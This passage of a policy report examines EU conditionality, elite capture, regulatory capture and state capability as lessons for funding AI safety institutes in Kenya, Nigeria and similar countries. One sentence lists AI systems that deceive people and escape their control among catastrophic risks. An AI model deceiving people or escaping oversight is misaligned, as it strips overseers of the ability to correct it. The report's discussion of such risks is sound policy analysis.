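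When people stop believing a promise, *p* falls, just as it does with an empty threat. Macedonia and Turkey both made early progress on democracy and the rule of law, then lost ground when it became clear that the EU would not reward them soon. Greece had blocked Macedonia's entry talks over the country's name, a dispute unrelated to its courts. In surveys between 2005 and 2010, more than half of EU respondents opposed Turkish membership, regardless of whether Turkey met the conditions.

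New members' compliance with the EU's single market rules did not fall after they joined, although Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had expected it to once they had the reward of membership. Between 2008 and 2015 most new members received fewer formal warnings over breaches of EU law than most older members, with Poland the main exception. The European Commission can take a government to court over these rules, and the court can impose fines. The countries that had built better specialised offices for applying EU law before joining also did better afterwards. So outside pressure can leave behind a working institution, at least where someone keeps enforcing the rules.

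Democracy and the independence of the courts fared worse. Governments in Hungary from 2010 and in Poland from 2015 concentrated power and weakened their opponents. The EU can suspend some of a member's rights for serious breaches, but only if all the other governments agree that a breach has occurred. When Hungary forced judges to retire early, the EU could act because the change also broke ordinary EU legislation. Hungary changed the rule, but it compensated the judges instead of giving them their jobs back. *Preventing Backsliding in Post-Communist Europe*, which uses data on 27 countries from 1995 to 2012, finds that most of the eastern members also became substantially worse at controlling corruption after they joined. Public support for the EU and pro-EU opposition parties in parliament helped to prevent this.

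Hungary later became a test of withholding money. In 2022 the EU froze funds over corruption and public purchasing under the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. *Von der Leyen says Hungary 'strengthened the rule of law'* (Zsiros, 2026) reports that the Commission released €4.2 billion of the frozen funds in September 2026, after the government of Orbán's successor, Péter Magyar, met the conditions. Eight in ten Hungarians had voted in the election that spring, according to *EU restores funding to Hungary after anti-corruption reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The freeze may have influenced some voters, but it did not persuade Orbán's government to meet the terms for this money, and Hungary met them once it had a government that wanted to.

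Nobody offers poorer countries a comparable reward for overseeing AI. The measurement network offers technical contacts, and development banks offer loans. The closest equivalent is access to the EU's market and data, which helped data protection laws spread.

### When people in the country disagree

The Hungarian case also shows a weakness in the idea of ownership, which can help to predict whether a reform will last but is no evidence that the reform is good. Orbán's government proposed its own changes to the courts, drafted them, paid for them and defended them for years, so it scores full marks on all four questions.

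Ownership may also be divided within a country. A donor that asked the ministry responsible for Kenya's identity cards would have heard that the country fully supported them. But the campaigners who challenged the cards in court were also Kenyan, and they relied on an Act that the Kenyan state had adopted.

Whether ownership inside or outside the government matters more depends on what the reform is for. A new tax system needs the finance ministry's support above all, because the ministry will run it. A law that protects people from the state needs owners outside the government, because it often restrains ministers. Campaigners, lawyers and opposition parties are likely to defend such a law, as the cases of campaigners in Kenya and opposition parties in eastern Europe suggest. An AI regulator may need support from both inside and outside the government, because ministries will be among the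 largest users of the systems it oversees.

Donors cannot solve this just by backing the side they prefer. If a foreign funder pays campaigners to sue a ministry, the ministry can call the case foreign interference, and some voters will agree. It is probably safer to support measures that anyone can use, such as low court fees, public records of which AI systems the government has bought, and a regulator that must answer complaints.

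### Whose AI safety agenda

The dispute over priorities in AI safety is largely about the first two questions, who proposes and who drafts. Most international work concentrates on catastrophic risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or systems that deceive people and escape their control. Liz Orembo, a Kenyan researcher on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that this leaves out much of what already harms people in Africa. She separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which come from how institutions use it. Her examples of deployment risks are a credit score that shuts informal workers out of borrowing, a welfare system that offers no appeal, and an identity scheme that people cannot refuse.

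A model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and still cause these harms. Orembo adds that tools such as transparency reports depend on courts, regulators and a press that can act on what the reports reveal. Where these are weak, a company can publish an honest report without any consequence. She also cites the UN Panel's finding that translation systems have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Research ICT Africa, where she works, raises related concerns about targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*. The Global South network's first projects reflect similar concerns in India.

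The reply is that catastrophic risks cross borders. A virus designed with a model's help would reach Lagos and Dhaka as well as London, and countries with fewer hospitals would probably suffer more. The break-in at Hugging Face involved two companies, but people in many countries rely on the models Hugging Face hosts. A government that gives such risks a low priority is still exposed to them. Orembo accepts that they are a legitimate concern and deserve serious attention.

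The disagreement is mainly about what a government with little money should do first. A small institute in Nairobi can do little to change how an American company trains its next model, since even established institutes rely on voluntary access. But it can find out whether a lending app treats market traders fairly, and a Kenyan regulator can act on the findings. On this argument, local work achieves more per shilling even if the global risk is greater. The counterargument is that if every small country puts local work first, a few governments will decide alone how safe the most capable models must be.

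Testing in local languages helps with both agendas. A tester in Kano who finds a gap in a model's Hausa protections helps to protect local users and to stop people elsewhere from exploiting the same gap with a translation program. Institutes in rich countries often lack the speakers to do this testing, so it is one of the few things they need that a poorer country can offer.

### What governments have asked for

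Orembo reports that most governments from the Global South talked about power and capacity at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. A delegate from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. South Africa asked for frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries, and Costa Rica's science minister argued that evidence about the risks of AI is concentrated in the same places as its infrastructure. These are requests for a share in drafting, and they differ from Orembo's own list. A country's own ministries often cause the harms from welfare systems and identity schemes, and diplomats have little reason to raise those abroad.

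The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which the Union's Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, names four kinds of risk, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026). Environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres that strain water supplies. System-level risks cover bias, discrimination and data protection. Structural risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI. The fourth group concerns African values and includes misinformation and the loss of local knowledge. None of the four centres on the dangerous abilities of the most capable models. Dozens of experts from across the continent contributed to the strategy, so its claim to African authorship is fairly strong. But it is not binding, and each government must decide whether to pay for any of it.

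National bills do not always follow these priorities. Okolo and Raji note that one of the four Nigerian AI bills that passed a second reading in December 2024 has no provisions on sustainability or inclusive growth, although the continental strategy stresses both. A 2023 Kenyan bill, which the Robotics Society of Kenya published, would create a society for robotics and AI and require licences. The bill was clearly written locally, but licensing may serve existing practitioners better than the public.

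India used its AI summit in February 2026 to shift the focus from safety towards access and development. Research ICT Africa counts 88 countries that signed the final declaration, compared with 29 governments at the first summit in Britain in 2023 and 61 countries in Paris in 2025. The declaration launched voluntary projects, including a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. Research ICT Africa calls its governance commitments minimal and thin in practice, and notes that it founded no new coalition. The first summits included far fewer governments, but they led to safety institutes and the network that connects them. More governments now help set the agenda, but so far they have agreed to fewer obligations.

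The answers to the four questions differ across the main efforts. The last column of the table is a judgement about who would have a reason to speak up.

| Effort | Who proposed it | Who drafted it | Who pays | Who might defend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI safety work | Indian government | Indian officials | Indian taxpayers | Research groups, which sent over 400 proposals in one round |
| African Union strategy | African Union | Experts from across Africa | Each member state, if it chooses | Officials and researchers who helped to write it |
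| AI 10 Billion | African Development Bank and UNDP | The two sponsors | Lenders, investors and donors, if they meet the target | Firms that receive finance |
| Indian summit declaration | India, as host | Signatory governments | Volunteers | Governments that want cheaper access to AI |

Only the Indian safety work has an identified domestic budget, and it is very small. People harmed by AI systems do not appear in the last column for any of the four efforts, because none has yet given them anything to use, such as a right to a second decision or an office that takes complaints.

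### Whether rival offers give countries more choice

A government with several offers can bargain. In Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's model, conditions are less effective when another power offers a comparable reward and demands less in return. But the rival has to be large enough. In 2016, the EU accounted for almost 75% of the western Balkans' trade, compared with 5.5% for China and 4.7% for Russia, so neither could easily replace it.

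Chinese, Western and UN programmes on AI compete mainly by offering training, computing power and places at meetings. Governments can accept help from several at once. Brazil and Kazakhstan, for example, belong to both WAICO and the UN's network of centres. Having several sources of help gives governments more courses to choose from and some protection against a donor that wants too much in return.

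It gives them much less choice over oversight. Neither WAICO nor the UN offers to test models for a particular government, and access to unreleased models still depends on the companies. More choice can also weaken useful conditions. If one lender requires a data protection law before it finances a digital identity system and another does not, a government can avoid passing the law by borrowing from the second. Its citizens then lack the kind of statute that Kenyan campaigners relied on in court.

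Governments could make better use of the competition between partners by asking each one for the same scarce resources. For example, Kenya could ask Britain, China and the UN to pay several years of salaries for Kenyan testers who choose their own subjects, and to provide access to models before release. Kenya would then learn which partners were willing to fund work they did not control.

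## Elite capture: how money, posts and rules are diverted

Even a programme that a government chose for itself can suffer elite capture, the diversion of its money, posts or rules to benefit a powerful few. Officials can steal the funds, and professionals can use the jobs and foreign contacts mainly to advance their careers. A ruling group can take over a new institution and use it against rivals, and companies can shape the rules meant to bind them. Theft is the easiest of these to measure because money leaves bank records.

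### Money: aid payments and offshore accounts

*Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) combines quarterly records of World Bank payments to each country from 1990 to 2010 with Bank for International Settlements data on how much each country's residents held in foreign banks. It covers the 22 countries that depended most on the World Bank, where Bank payments averaged at least 2% of GDP a year. It divides 45 financial centres into 17 havens known for bank secrecy, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, and 28 others, such as Germany and France.

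When a country received aid worth 1% of its GDP, its residents' deposits in havens grew by about 3.4% in the same quarter, while their deposits in the other centres did not grow. Haven deposits averaged 2.2% of GDP, so the increase was worth about 0.075% of GDP (3.4% of 2.2%). That is 7.5 cents for each dollar of aid, which the study calls an implied leakage rate of 7.5%.

A war or a banking crisis could have produced the same pattern by bringing in aid and driving out private money. To test this, the economists looked at the four quarters before and after each payment and found no unusual growth in haven deposits. The result also held when they excluded periods of war, natural disaster and financial crisis, and when they replaced actual payments with those predicted from loans approved earlier.

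The flows to havens were smaller where local firms had won more of the work, which weakens another possible explanation, that local contractors were banking their fees abroad, perhaps to avoid tax. The flows were larger in more corrupt countries and for projects that the Bank's evaluators later judged unsatisfactory, although most of these differences were not statistically significant. The economists could not see who owned the accounts. They infer that the owners were rich and well connected, because studies of leaked and official records find that offshore wealth belongs overwhelmingly to the very richest people.

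The 7.5% is an average for highly aid-dependent countries, which together received only about a tenth of the World Bank's payments. When the economists widened the sample to 46 countries, the rate fell to about 4%, which they could not statistically distinguish from zero. The rate was about 15% in the seven most dependent countries. These figures leave out money spent on houses or hidden behind shell companies, so the true losses may be higher.

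The study's 7.5% figure covers World Bank payments of all kinds, including general budget support for governments, so it gives no direct evidence about legal reform. A court project spends much of its money on consultants, training and equipment, and donors often pay the consultants themselves. This probably leaves officials less cash to steal, but it gives them contracts, jobs and trips to hand out.

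### Posts: careers built on reform

Bryant Garth, an American legal scholar, and Yves Dezalay, a French sociologist, have studied why lawyers in poorer countries adopt American legal ideas. Garth's *Law and Society as Law and Development* (2003) explains that American reformers look abroad for people like themselves, and "eager importers" there have good reasons to respond. Even if the courts stay as they were, a lawyer who works with the latest American theories gains status at home from the American connection, and the reformers can point to that lawyer as proof that the country wants the reform.

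Garth and Dezalay observed a similar exchange in the International Council for Commercial Arbitration, a group of leading private judges of business disputes. The council wants members from developing countries, and local lawyers gain credibility by joining. Members may offer a "Third World perspective", but it succeeds only if it makes the existing system look more legitimate. Other members would be much less willing to listen to someone who attacked the system.

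South Africa shows how professionals can gain while the organisations they built decline. Under apartheid, the Ford Foundation and other funders supported human rights groups there, which Garth counts among the movement's successes. He adds that after repressive governments fell in South Africa and Latin America, such groups tended to shrink or be absorbed by the state. Arthur Chaskalson, who helped found the Legal Resources Centre, a public interest law firm, in 1979, became the first president of the new Constitutional Court in 1994. Few people would call his appointment a loss to the country, and foreign money did not make his reputation, since he had already helped defend Nelson Mandela in the 1960s.

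So this kind of capture can happen without dishonesty. At CEPED in Brazil, too, the graduates went on to good careers while the centre lost its American funding. Garth notes that American-style corporate law firms did much better than public interest law and drew local talent into serving large companies. A donor that trains AI specialists could see the same result if the best of them leave for AI companies.

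### Power: ruling groups and donor-built institutions

*The Peacebuilding Puzzle* (Barma, 2017) follows what happened to new institutions in Cambodia, East Timor and Afghanistan after the United Nations helped end wars and set up governments there. Barma, who had worked on governance reform at the World Bank, spoke to more than a hundred people for the research. She argues that foreign peacebuilders wanted effective and legitimate government, while the local leaders they worked with mostly wanted to stay in power.

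Barma traces this through three periods. Foreign governments first needed leaders who could sign a peace settlement. They then gave many of these leaders a role in the transitional government, and with it influence over new ministries and elections. After the foreigners left, the leaders used the institutions to reward their followers and shut out opponents. She calls the result neopatrimonial, meaning that the state has modern laws and offices but its leaders govern through personal favours. One group dominated in Cambodia, while leaders in East Timor shared the benefits more widely and those in Afghanistan competed for them.

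In 1993 the party of Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, narrowly lost an election run by the UN. The party still controlled most of the army and civil service, and he insisted on sharing the post of prime minister with the winner, whom he removed by force in 1997. In 2017 the Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party at the government's request. Cambodia had the elections and supreme court its foreign backers had wanted, but the ruling party used the court to remove its strongest rival from the elections.

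Barma accepts that all three countries were better off than before the UN arrived, although she wrote before the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021. Three cases cannot show what would have happened without the UN, and Kenya and Nigeria do not have foreigners helping to run their governments. But her account shows that capacity building, which donors usually treat as good in itself, can also make an institution more useful to a ruler who wants to misuse it.

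### Rules: Nigeria's AI strategy

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator, or a set of rules, serves the companies it should control. Samuel Ugwumba, a legal scholar at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, thinks this is happening to AI policy in Africa, and Nigeria is his main example. In *Why ‘Development’ Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance*, he claims that Google's *AI Sprinters* report guided Nigeria's AI strategy, that the government created the strategy workshop together with Meta, Google and Microsoft, and that Google committed $2.1 million to support the strategy. Other records support parts of each claim.

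The first claim is largely right. In August 2024 the communications ministry published a draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (FMCIDE, 2024). It lists the four recommendations in Google's report as considerations that would "guide the Nigerian AI strategy". The first is the complete adoption of cloud-first policies, under which public bodies rent computing power from companies such as Google before they consider running their own machines. But the draft also relies on UNESCO, the World Economic Forum, the US standards agency and several consulting firms. Its infrastructure chapter goes against Google's advice, with plans for national computing centres, a preference for Nigerian hardware and software, and less dependence on foreign technology.

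The claim about the workshop is partly right. The ministry hosted the four-day workshop in April 2024, with more than 120 participants. In the draft, the ministry thanked a business school, a Nigerian non-profit and several public agencies, but none of the three companies by name. But Techpoint Africa's *Nigeria launches first multilingual LLM after drafting initial National AI Strategy* lists all three among the contributors to $3.5 million of early funding for the strategy. UN agencies, Nigerian public bodies and the foundation Luminate also contributed. A data-centre company, 21st Century Technologies, gave $2 million of the total.

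The final version, NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), carries the name of the government's AI centre and lists 151 contributors. Of these, 22 worked for five large foreign technology companies: seven for Huawei, five each for Meta and Microsoft, three for Amazon and two for Google. Ugwumba does not mention Huawei, which had the most contributors of the five. About a dozen contributors came from Nigerian government bodies, including one from the data protection authority. Academics were the largest group, and the list includes no trade union or consumer group. *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026), a study of Ghana's strategy, cites research that found a similar pattern in national AI policy, which officials, experts and companies often shape while the people it affects are less visible.

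The government did not receive the $2.1 million. Olumide Balogun, Google's director for West Africa, writes in *Partnering for Nigeria's AI-powered future* that the money goes to non-profit organisations, which will use it to teach AI in universities, run a competition for developers, promote online safety and help public institutions defend themselves against cyberattacks. In a separate programme for ten start-ups, Google offered up to $3.5 million in credits for its own cloud service. A start-up that builds its product on free credits may find it expensive to move to another provider later, so this offer serves Google's interests more directly than the training does.

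More broadly, Ugwumba objects to the strategy's reliance on the word "development". He argues that the word can justify both more foreign investment and less foreign dependence, so officials cannot use it to decide when to refuse a company. It also makes companies that officials ought to regulate look like donors. He would replace it with checkable objectives, such as the same minimum pay for outsourced AI workers as for people in similar domestic jobs.

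### Companies and the agencies that oversee them

A citation in a strategy may matter less than the ties between companies and the agencies that apply rules. Techeconomy's *Nigeria AI strategy* (2026) reported in March 2026 that the strategy was still awaiting final approval from the National Assembly. Nigeria's agencies already have powers over AI.

Since February 2025, Nigerian federal bodies have needed approval from the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) to buy AI systems worth ₦10 million (roughly $7,000) or more, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy. That July, NITDA renewed a partnership with Google after a meeting with the company's head of government affairs for cloud services (Olomu, 2025, *Nigeria, Google unite to boost AI and digitise education*). Microsoft also organised an AI summit with NITDA and the telecoms company MTN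 (Nairametrics, *Microsoft pushes Nigeria to operationalise AI for measurable impact*). NITDA therefore decides whether ministries may buy AI systems while promoting AI alongside the companies that sell them.

Microsoft also supported training for the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, which enforces data law against companies that include Microsoft. The government's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (NCAIR, 2026) reports the training as an achievement. Data Science Nigeria, a non-profit, delivered the training, which covered AI, data governance and privacy. The ministry had thanked the non-profit for its support in preparing the strategy, and the non-profit's founder wrote the preface to the government's 2026 review. OECD's *AI Talent Development* (2025) records a ₦2.8 billion grant to Data Science Nigeria from Google's charitable arm. None of this shows that anyone acted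 improperly, and a country with few AI specialists will keep calling on the same ones. But the commission would be safer with at least one trainer not funded by the companies it investigates.

The usual reply is that companies have expertise and money that governments lack, which is plainly true in Nigeria. The ministry's draft puts the country's research spending at about 0.2% of GDP, against a world average of 2.2%, and cites an estimate that only 3% of its IT professionals work on AI and robotics. Its section on funding mechanisms is empty. BusinessDay's Folake Balogun reports that a 2025 review of African AI policy praised Nigeria's implementation but found too little committed finance. Without Microsoft, the data protection commission might have had no training in AI. Companies also know which tests are practical, and officials who never consult them may write rules that nobody can follow.

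This is a good reason to ask companies for information, and even for money to teach students. It is a weaker reason to let them pay for training the officials who would investigate them, because a foundation or a foreign regulator could cover the small cost. Company funding has not protected every contributor in Nigeria. In July 2024, three months after the workshop, the competition and consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million over its handling of WhatsApp users' data. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025, and Meta threatened to withdraw services from the country. The commission has its own law and did not depend on the ministry that ran the workshop.

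### What a small AI institute has most to fear

Theft is probably the smallest danger, because a testing institute has a small budget and spends most of it on salaries. If an institute with $2 million a year lost 7.5% of it, the loss would be $150,000, which is serious, but the institute could still do its work. Nothing in the study of offshore accounts predicts a loss at that rate for such an institute.

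Patronage could do more harm in a small institute, because it has so few posts. If a minister gives two of ten testing jobs to unqualified relatives of political allies, the institute loses a fifth of its testing capacity. Ministers can also hand out foreign travel as a favour. The measurement network has met in San Francisco, San Diego and Seoul, and the trips may go to senior officials who never test a model. Garth's account of the arbitration council suggests that delegates who value their next invitation will keep their criticisms mild.

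Influence by AI companies is the most likely threat over the longer term. An institute's director has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies because they control access to unreleased models. Companies can also offer training, and testers may hope to work for them one day. At first, companies have little to gain from influencing an institute that nobody has to obey. A rule that ministries may buy only systems that have passed the institute's tests would give the results force, but it would also give companies a financial reason to seek favourable reports.

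Misuse by the government itself is less likely for now, but the harm could be much greater. An official who can order a company to block dangerous answers could also order it to block answers to political questions. China's standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, already lists incitement to subvert state power alongside discrimination and breaches of privacy among the risks that providers should test for. Chinese models may still reflect this testing when other countries adopt them.

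There is no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a country without a frontier developer using an AI safety institute for censorship or surveillance, and most institutes cannot issue orders. The concern is what future laws might allow. Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, warn that predictive software and biometric tracking can strengthen oppressive governments, and that many oversight bodies lack money and technical skill. Effoduh was one of the 151 contributors to Nigeria's strategy, so the consultation included at least one critic. A safer law would limit an institute's powers to named dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and let anyone affected by an order challenge it in court.

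### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The best evidence concerns money. In 2007 the economist Benjamin Olken published an experiment on road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. In randomly chosen villages, the government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%. Missing spending, the gap between what villages reported and what engineers estimated the roads had cost, fell by eight percentage points. However, officials in the audited villages gave more of the project jobs to their relatives, so some of the capture seems to have moved from money to posts. Inviting more villagers to project meetings had little effect on missing spending on average.

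In their study of offshore accounts, Andersen and colleagues compare their 7.5% with an earlier estimate that, in countries with weak political institutions, about 15% of oil income leaks to havens. They suggest that donors' monitoring explains the difference, but the comparison is loose because the two studies cover different countries. They also find no clear change after 2009, when havens began to share more information with foreign tax authorities, although their estimates for the later years are imprecise.

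The evidence for protecting posts and rules is much thinner.

| Safeguard | How an AI institute could use it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | An independent auditor checks spending, appointments and travel | Strong for money in Indonesia, where hiring of relatives rose |
| Public meetings | Citizens' groups review the budget | Little average effect on missing money in Indonesia |
| A separate enforcer | The institute tests, and a competition or data protection authority imposes fines | One Nigerian case, the Meta fine |
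| Court challenges | People affected by an order or a system can sue | One Kenyan case, on identity cards |
| Published contributors and funders | The institute lists who paid for its training and commented on its drafts | Makes influence visible; no good evidence that it reduces it |
| A waiting period before joining an AI company | Senior testers wait a year or two | Untested for AI institutes, and may deter good applicants |

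Nigeria's list of 151 names let people count how many contributors worked for companies, and governments can publish such lists at almost no cost. A waiting period is harder to recommend to an institute that already struggles to hire, unless it pays testers during the wait. Given what happened in Indonesia, a funder that pays for only one audit a year should have it cover the staff list as well as the accounts.

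## Slow institutions and short projects

Audits, fair hiring and a record of sound decisions help protect an agency from capture, but they take years to build, and donors often plan in periods of three to five years. A reform can therefore fail for lack of time even when a country adapts a foreign law carefully, its own government wants the law, and nobody steals the money. The new regulator still has to hire and train people, decide its first cases, lose some appeals and correct its procedures. If the money runs out in the fourth year, the staff may still be learning the job.

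### How long weak states would take

State capability is a government's ability to carry out the policies it has adopted. *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2016) illustrates it with an experiment on postal services. Researchers sent ten wrongly addressed letters to each of 159 countries, all of which had signed a convention to return such letters within 30 days. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all ten within 90 days. Twenty-five countries, including Egypt and Ghana, returned none in that time.

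The paper became the opening chapter of *Building State Capability*, a book by the same three researchers that estimates how fast capability grows. They combined three sets of ratings, on matters such as corruption, the quality of the bureaucracy and public services, into a scale from 0 (about Somalia's level) to 10 (Singapore's). They called a score of 4 or more "middle" and a score above 6.5, just above Uruguay's, "strong". They then extended each country's average yearly change since 1996 in a straight line.

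Bangladesh scored 3.26 in 2012 and was gaining about 0.013 points a year. At that pace it would reach the middle group in about 57 years, since (4 − 3.26) ÷ 0.013 ≈ 57, and strong capability in 244. Of the 102 developing countries in the study, 70 had falling scores, including Kenya, Nigeria, India and China, so by this method they would never become strong. Of the 49 countries with weak or very weak capability, only Niger, Guinea-Bissau and Liberia would become strong within 90 years. All three were recovering from very low scores, and two had recently begun to decline again.

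An earlier version of the estimates looked back further. In 2010 Pritchett and colleagues assumed that every country had started at independence with the capability Somalia had in 2008. The time to reach a target is then

years = (target − score now) ÷ (score now − Somalia's score) × years since independence

The table applies this formula to the scores they published, with India's score, a moderate one, as the target.

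| Index | Nigeria: years to reach India's level | Haiti: years to reach India's level |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 25 | 240 |
| Government effectiveness | 30 | 200 |
| Quality of government | 80 | 1,340 |
| Efficient use of resources | 110 | 1,280 |

The estimates are too unstable to use for any single country, and the researchers present them as arithmetic, not forecasts. Nigeria would need one generation or four, depending on the index, and by the later method it would never get there. All the ratings are judgements by outside organisations. The two sets the book used to measure change have a correlation of only 0.55. The compilers of one set rescale it every year, so it shows only whether a country moved relative to others. Assuming that countries started at Somalia's level at independence makes most of them look faster than they were, because many had more capability than that.

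Another criticism is that the ratings miss progress that matters. In Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011), Terence Wood points out that health and education improved in most of the poorest countries while their governance scores barely moved. Capability also varies within a country. India's score was falling in the years before it put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014, and its Election Commission runs fair elections for the world's largest electorate. A low national score therefore doesn't mean that an AI institute will fail. It is better evidence about the courts, ministries and police that would have to act on the institute's findings.

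The World Bank's *World Development Report* (2011) looked at the best performers instead. The twenty fastest countries took an average of 41 years to reach a basic threshold on the rule of law, and the single fastest took 17. For government effectiveness, the figures were 36 and 13 years. Pritchett helped make these calculations too, so they are not an independent check. They also use ratings that cover only 24 years, from 1985 to 2009, so the 41-year average must be partly an extrapolation. But even 17 years is longer than three five-year projects in a row. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2013), the journal version of the 2010 paper, concludes that short programmes in the weakest states are unlikely to be able to show real success.

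### Too many duties too early

Donors and governments often respond to slow progress by asking for more, which can lead to premature load bearing. According to *Building State Capability*, for example, the rate that customs officers in Kenya and Pakistan collected on imports rose with the official tariff until the tariff reached about 60%. Beyond that, a higher tariff brought in no more per shipment, probably because importers gained more by evading it and officers gained more by letting them.

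*The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing* (Pritchett, 2019) reports that the legal procedure for getting a building permit in Sudan took 270 days in 2014. But of 108 firms that had obtained a permit, 101 said it took less than 15 days, and the median was five. Among the countries with the weakest administrations, those with longer legal procedures had more of these quick permits. Pritchett takes this as evidence that strict rules cause weak offices to break down. The cause could also run the other way, because officials who sell exemptions have a reason to want long procedures.

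India's bankruptcy reform, designed and paid for by the government rather than a donor, shows how quickly work can build up for a new legal body. The Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code came into effect in May 2016 and made the new National Company Law Tribunal responsible for companies that cannot pay their debts, as well as ordinary company disputes. About a year later, according to The Leap Blog (2017), the government and the central bank decided to put 12 big defaults through the new process, and tens of thousands of other cases looked likely to follow.

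The economist Ajay Shah thought this was the wrong order. In BloombergQuint's *Sequencing in the construction of State capacity in the bankruptcy process*, he argued that a new court should start with many small cases. The law gave creditors 180 days to agree on a rescue, after which the company would be broken up. Suppose the best bid at the deadline is 40 rupees and a rival later offers 41. A judge who accepts the late offer gains a rupee for the creditors but teaches future bidders to wait. Refusing is fairly easy when it costs one million rupees, but much harder when it costs 100 billion and the losing side has hired the best lawyers in the country. A few early rulings that accept late bids can weaken every later deadline.

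Ten years after the law passed, the tribunal was badly behind. The India Forum's *Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code at 10 and the Road Ahead* (2026) reports that it has 14 days to admit a case but usually takes at least six months, and that cases with a 330-day limit take more than 700 days on average. The tribunal has always had 63 judges' posts. When many were vacant, a judge might hear Hyderabad's cases in the morning and Ahmedabad's by video in the afternoon. By March 2025 each judge had about 510 complex insolvency cases waiting. The Supreme Court called the delays "grim", and in 2026 parliament created a new procedure that keeps most of the work outside the tribunal.

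The tribunal took on too much, missed its deadlines and lost some of its standing, and cases can now bypass it. Even so, lenders recover about 30% of what they are owed, compared with 15–20% under the old system, and cases take about two years instead of six to eight. Following Shah's advice would also have had a drawback, because the 12 big defaulters owed roughly a quarter of the banks' bad loans. The clearest mistake was probably keeping the number of judges fixed when the government could have raised it at any time.

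Juwana's (2005) *Reform of Economic Laws and Its Effects on the Post-Crisis Indonesian Economy* describes how the International Monetary Fund made a new bankruptcy law a condition of its loans to Indonesia after the 1997 financial crisis. In April 1998 the government issued about 90 amendments by emergency decree, partly to avoid a long debate in parliament, and they took effect four months later. A new Commercial Court had to set a hearing date within 48 hours of each petition and hold the hearing within 20 days, or 25 in some cases. Bankruptcy filings had averaged one a year nationwide, but in 1999 the Jakarta court alone received 100, according to *The effects of reforming regulation in resolving insolvency towards EODB rank improvement*. Later laws extended the court's jurisdiction to intellectual property disputes.

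The court often ruled against the foreign creditors whom the reform was supposed to help. Juwana attributes this partly to judges' fear that foreigners would take over Indonesian companies. More time would have helped with training, but it might not have persuaded the judges that the law was Indonesia's own.

### What project funding does to an agency

A project's timetable can be much shorter than the time its task needs, as Afghanistan's land registry shows. *Building State Capability* recounts that in 1963 USAID paid for a land survey department in Kabul, which began work three years later. By 1977 the department had surveyed 45% of landowners and a fifth of the arable land, at enormous cost, but had issued no title deeds. Then the revolution ended the work. Three decades later, a new national strategy promised to start registering land titles in all urban and rural areas by the end of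 2008.

Donors have their own reasons to hurry. Parks, Buntaine and Buch wrote in Good Authority in 2017 that aid agencies are under intense pressure to show measurable results soon. They quote Andrew Natsios, who ran USAID from 2001 to 2006, as saying that the easiest programmes to measure are "the least transformational". World Bank policy was to move staff to another country or sector after three to seven years, so the official who negotiates a project often leaves before it ends.

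An agency with several donors must also satisfy each of them. Eckhard Deutscher and Sara Fyson of the OECD reported in 2008 that Vietnam received 791 visits from donor missions in 2005, more than two a day. In parts of Tanzania, health workers spent over 20 days a quarter writing reports for donors. If a testing institute's ten staff each spent even five days a quarter on such reports, they would use 200 working days a year, almost one full-time post.

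The best staff then leave, often for the donors themselves. Stephen Knack and Aminur Rahman's 2007 study of donor fragmentation cites a World Bank farming project in Kenya that paid local staff $3,000 to $6,000 a month when a senior government economist earned about $250. Of 20 Kenyan government economists whose master's degrees donors had funded between 1977 and 1985, 15 were working for aid agencies, charities or their projects by 1994. Knack and Rahman also compared countries from 1982 to 2001 and found that the quality of the bureaucracy fell more where many donors each gave a small share of the aid. They argue that a donor with a small share gains from hiring a ministry's best people and bears little of the damage. Countries in trouble may also attract more small donors, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the decline the donors caused.

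The staff who stay can split into two groups. *Building State Capability* describes a few well-educated officials, often English speakers, who deal with foreign consultants and know what donors want to hear. The rest deal with the public, are told they "lack capacity", and gradually lose interest in the reform. In an AI institute, the first group would attend the network meetings and the second would answer complaints about a benefits system.

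### When the donor leaves suddenly

CEPED in Brazil lost its American donors over several years, but USAID's partners had only days to adjust to the aid freeze of 2025. On 20 January President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid, and the State Department soon told most contractors to stop work. On 10 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83% of USAID's programmes, about 5,200 contracts. On 1 July the agency stopped running foreign aid, and the State Department took over the remaining programmes.

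Justice and governance programmes were among those affected. The American Bar Association, which had trained judges and lawyers abroad for decades, and Democracy International, a contractor that works on elections and governance, joined a lawsuit against the freeze. They complained, among other things, that the government had stopped paying for finished work. In March the Supreme Court refused to block a judge's order to pay about $2 billion of these bills. Other donors could not make up the shortfall. Britain had announced in February that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027.

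Sudden cuts do the most harm where a project pays for something an institution needs every month. A court whose case-tracking software depends on a foreign contractor can lose track of who is in custody and for how long, whereas a judge who has taken a course keeps what she learned. Researchers soon published estimates of the deaths that cuts to health programmes might cause, but damage to a court is harder to see because it may appear only as longer waits.

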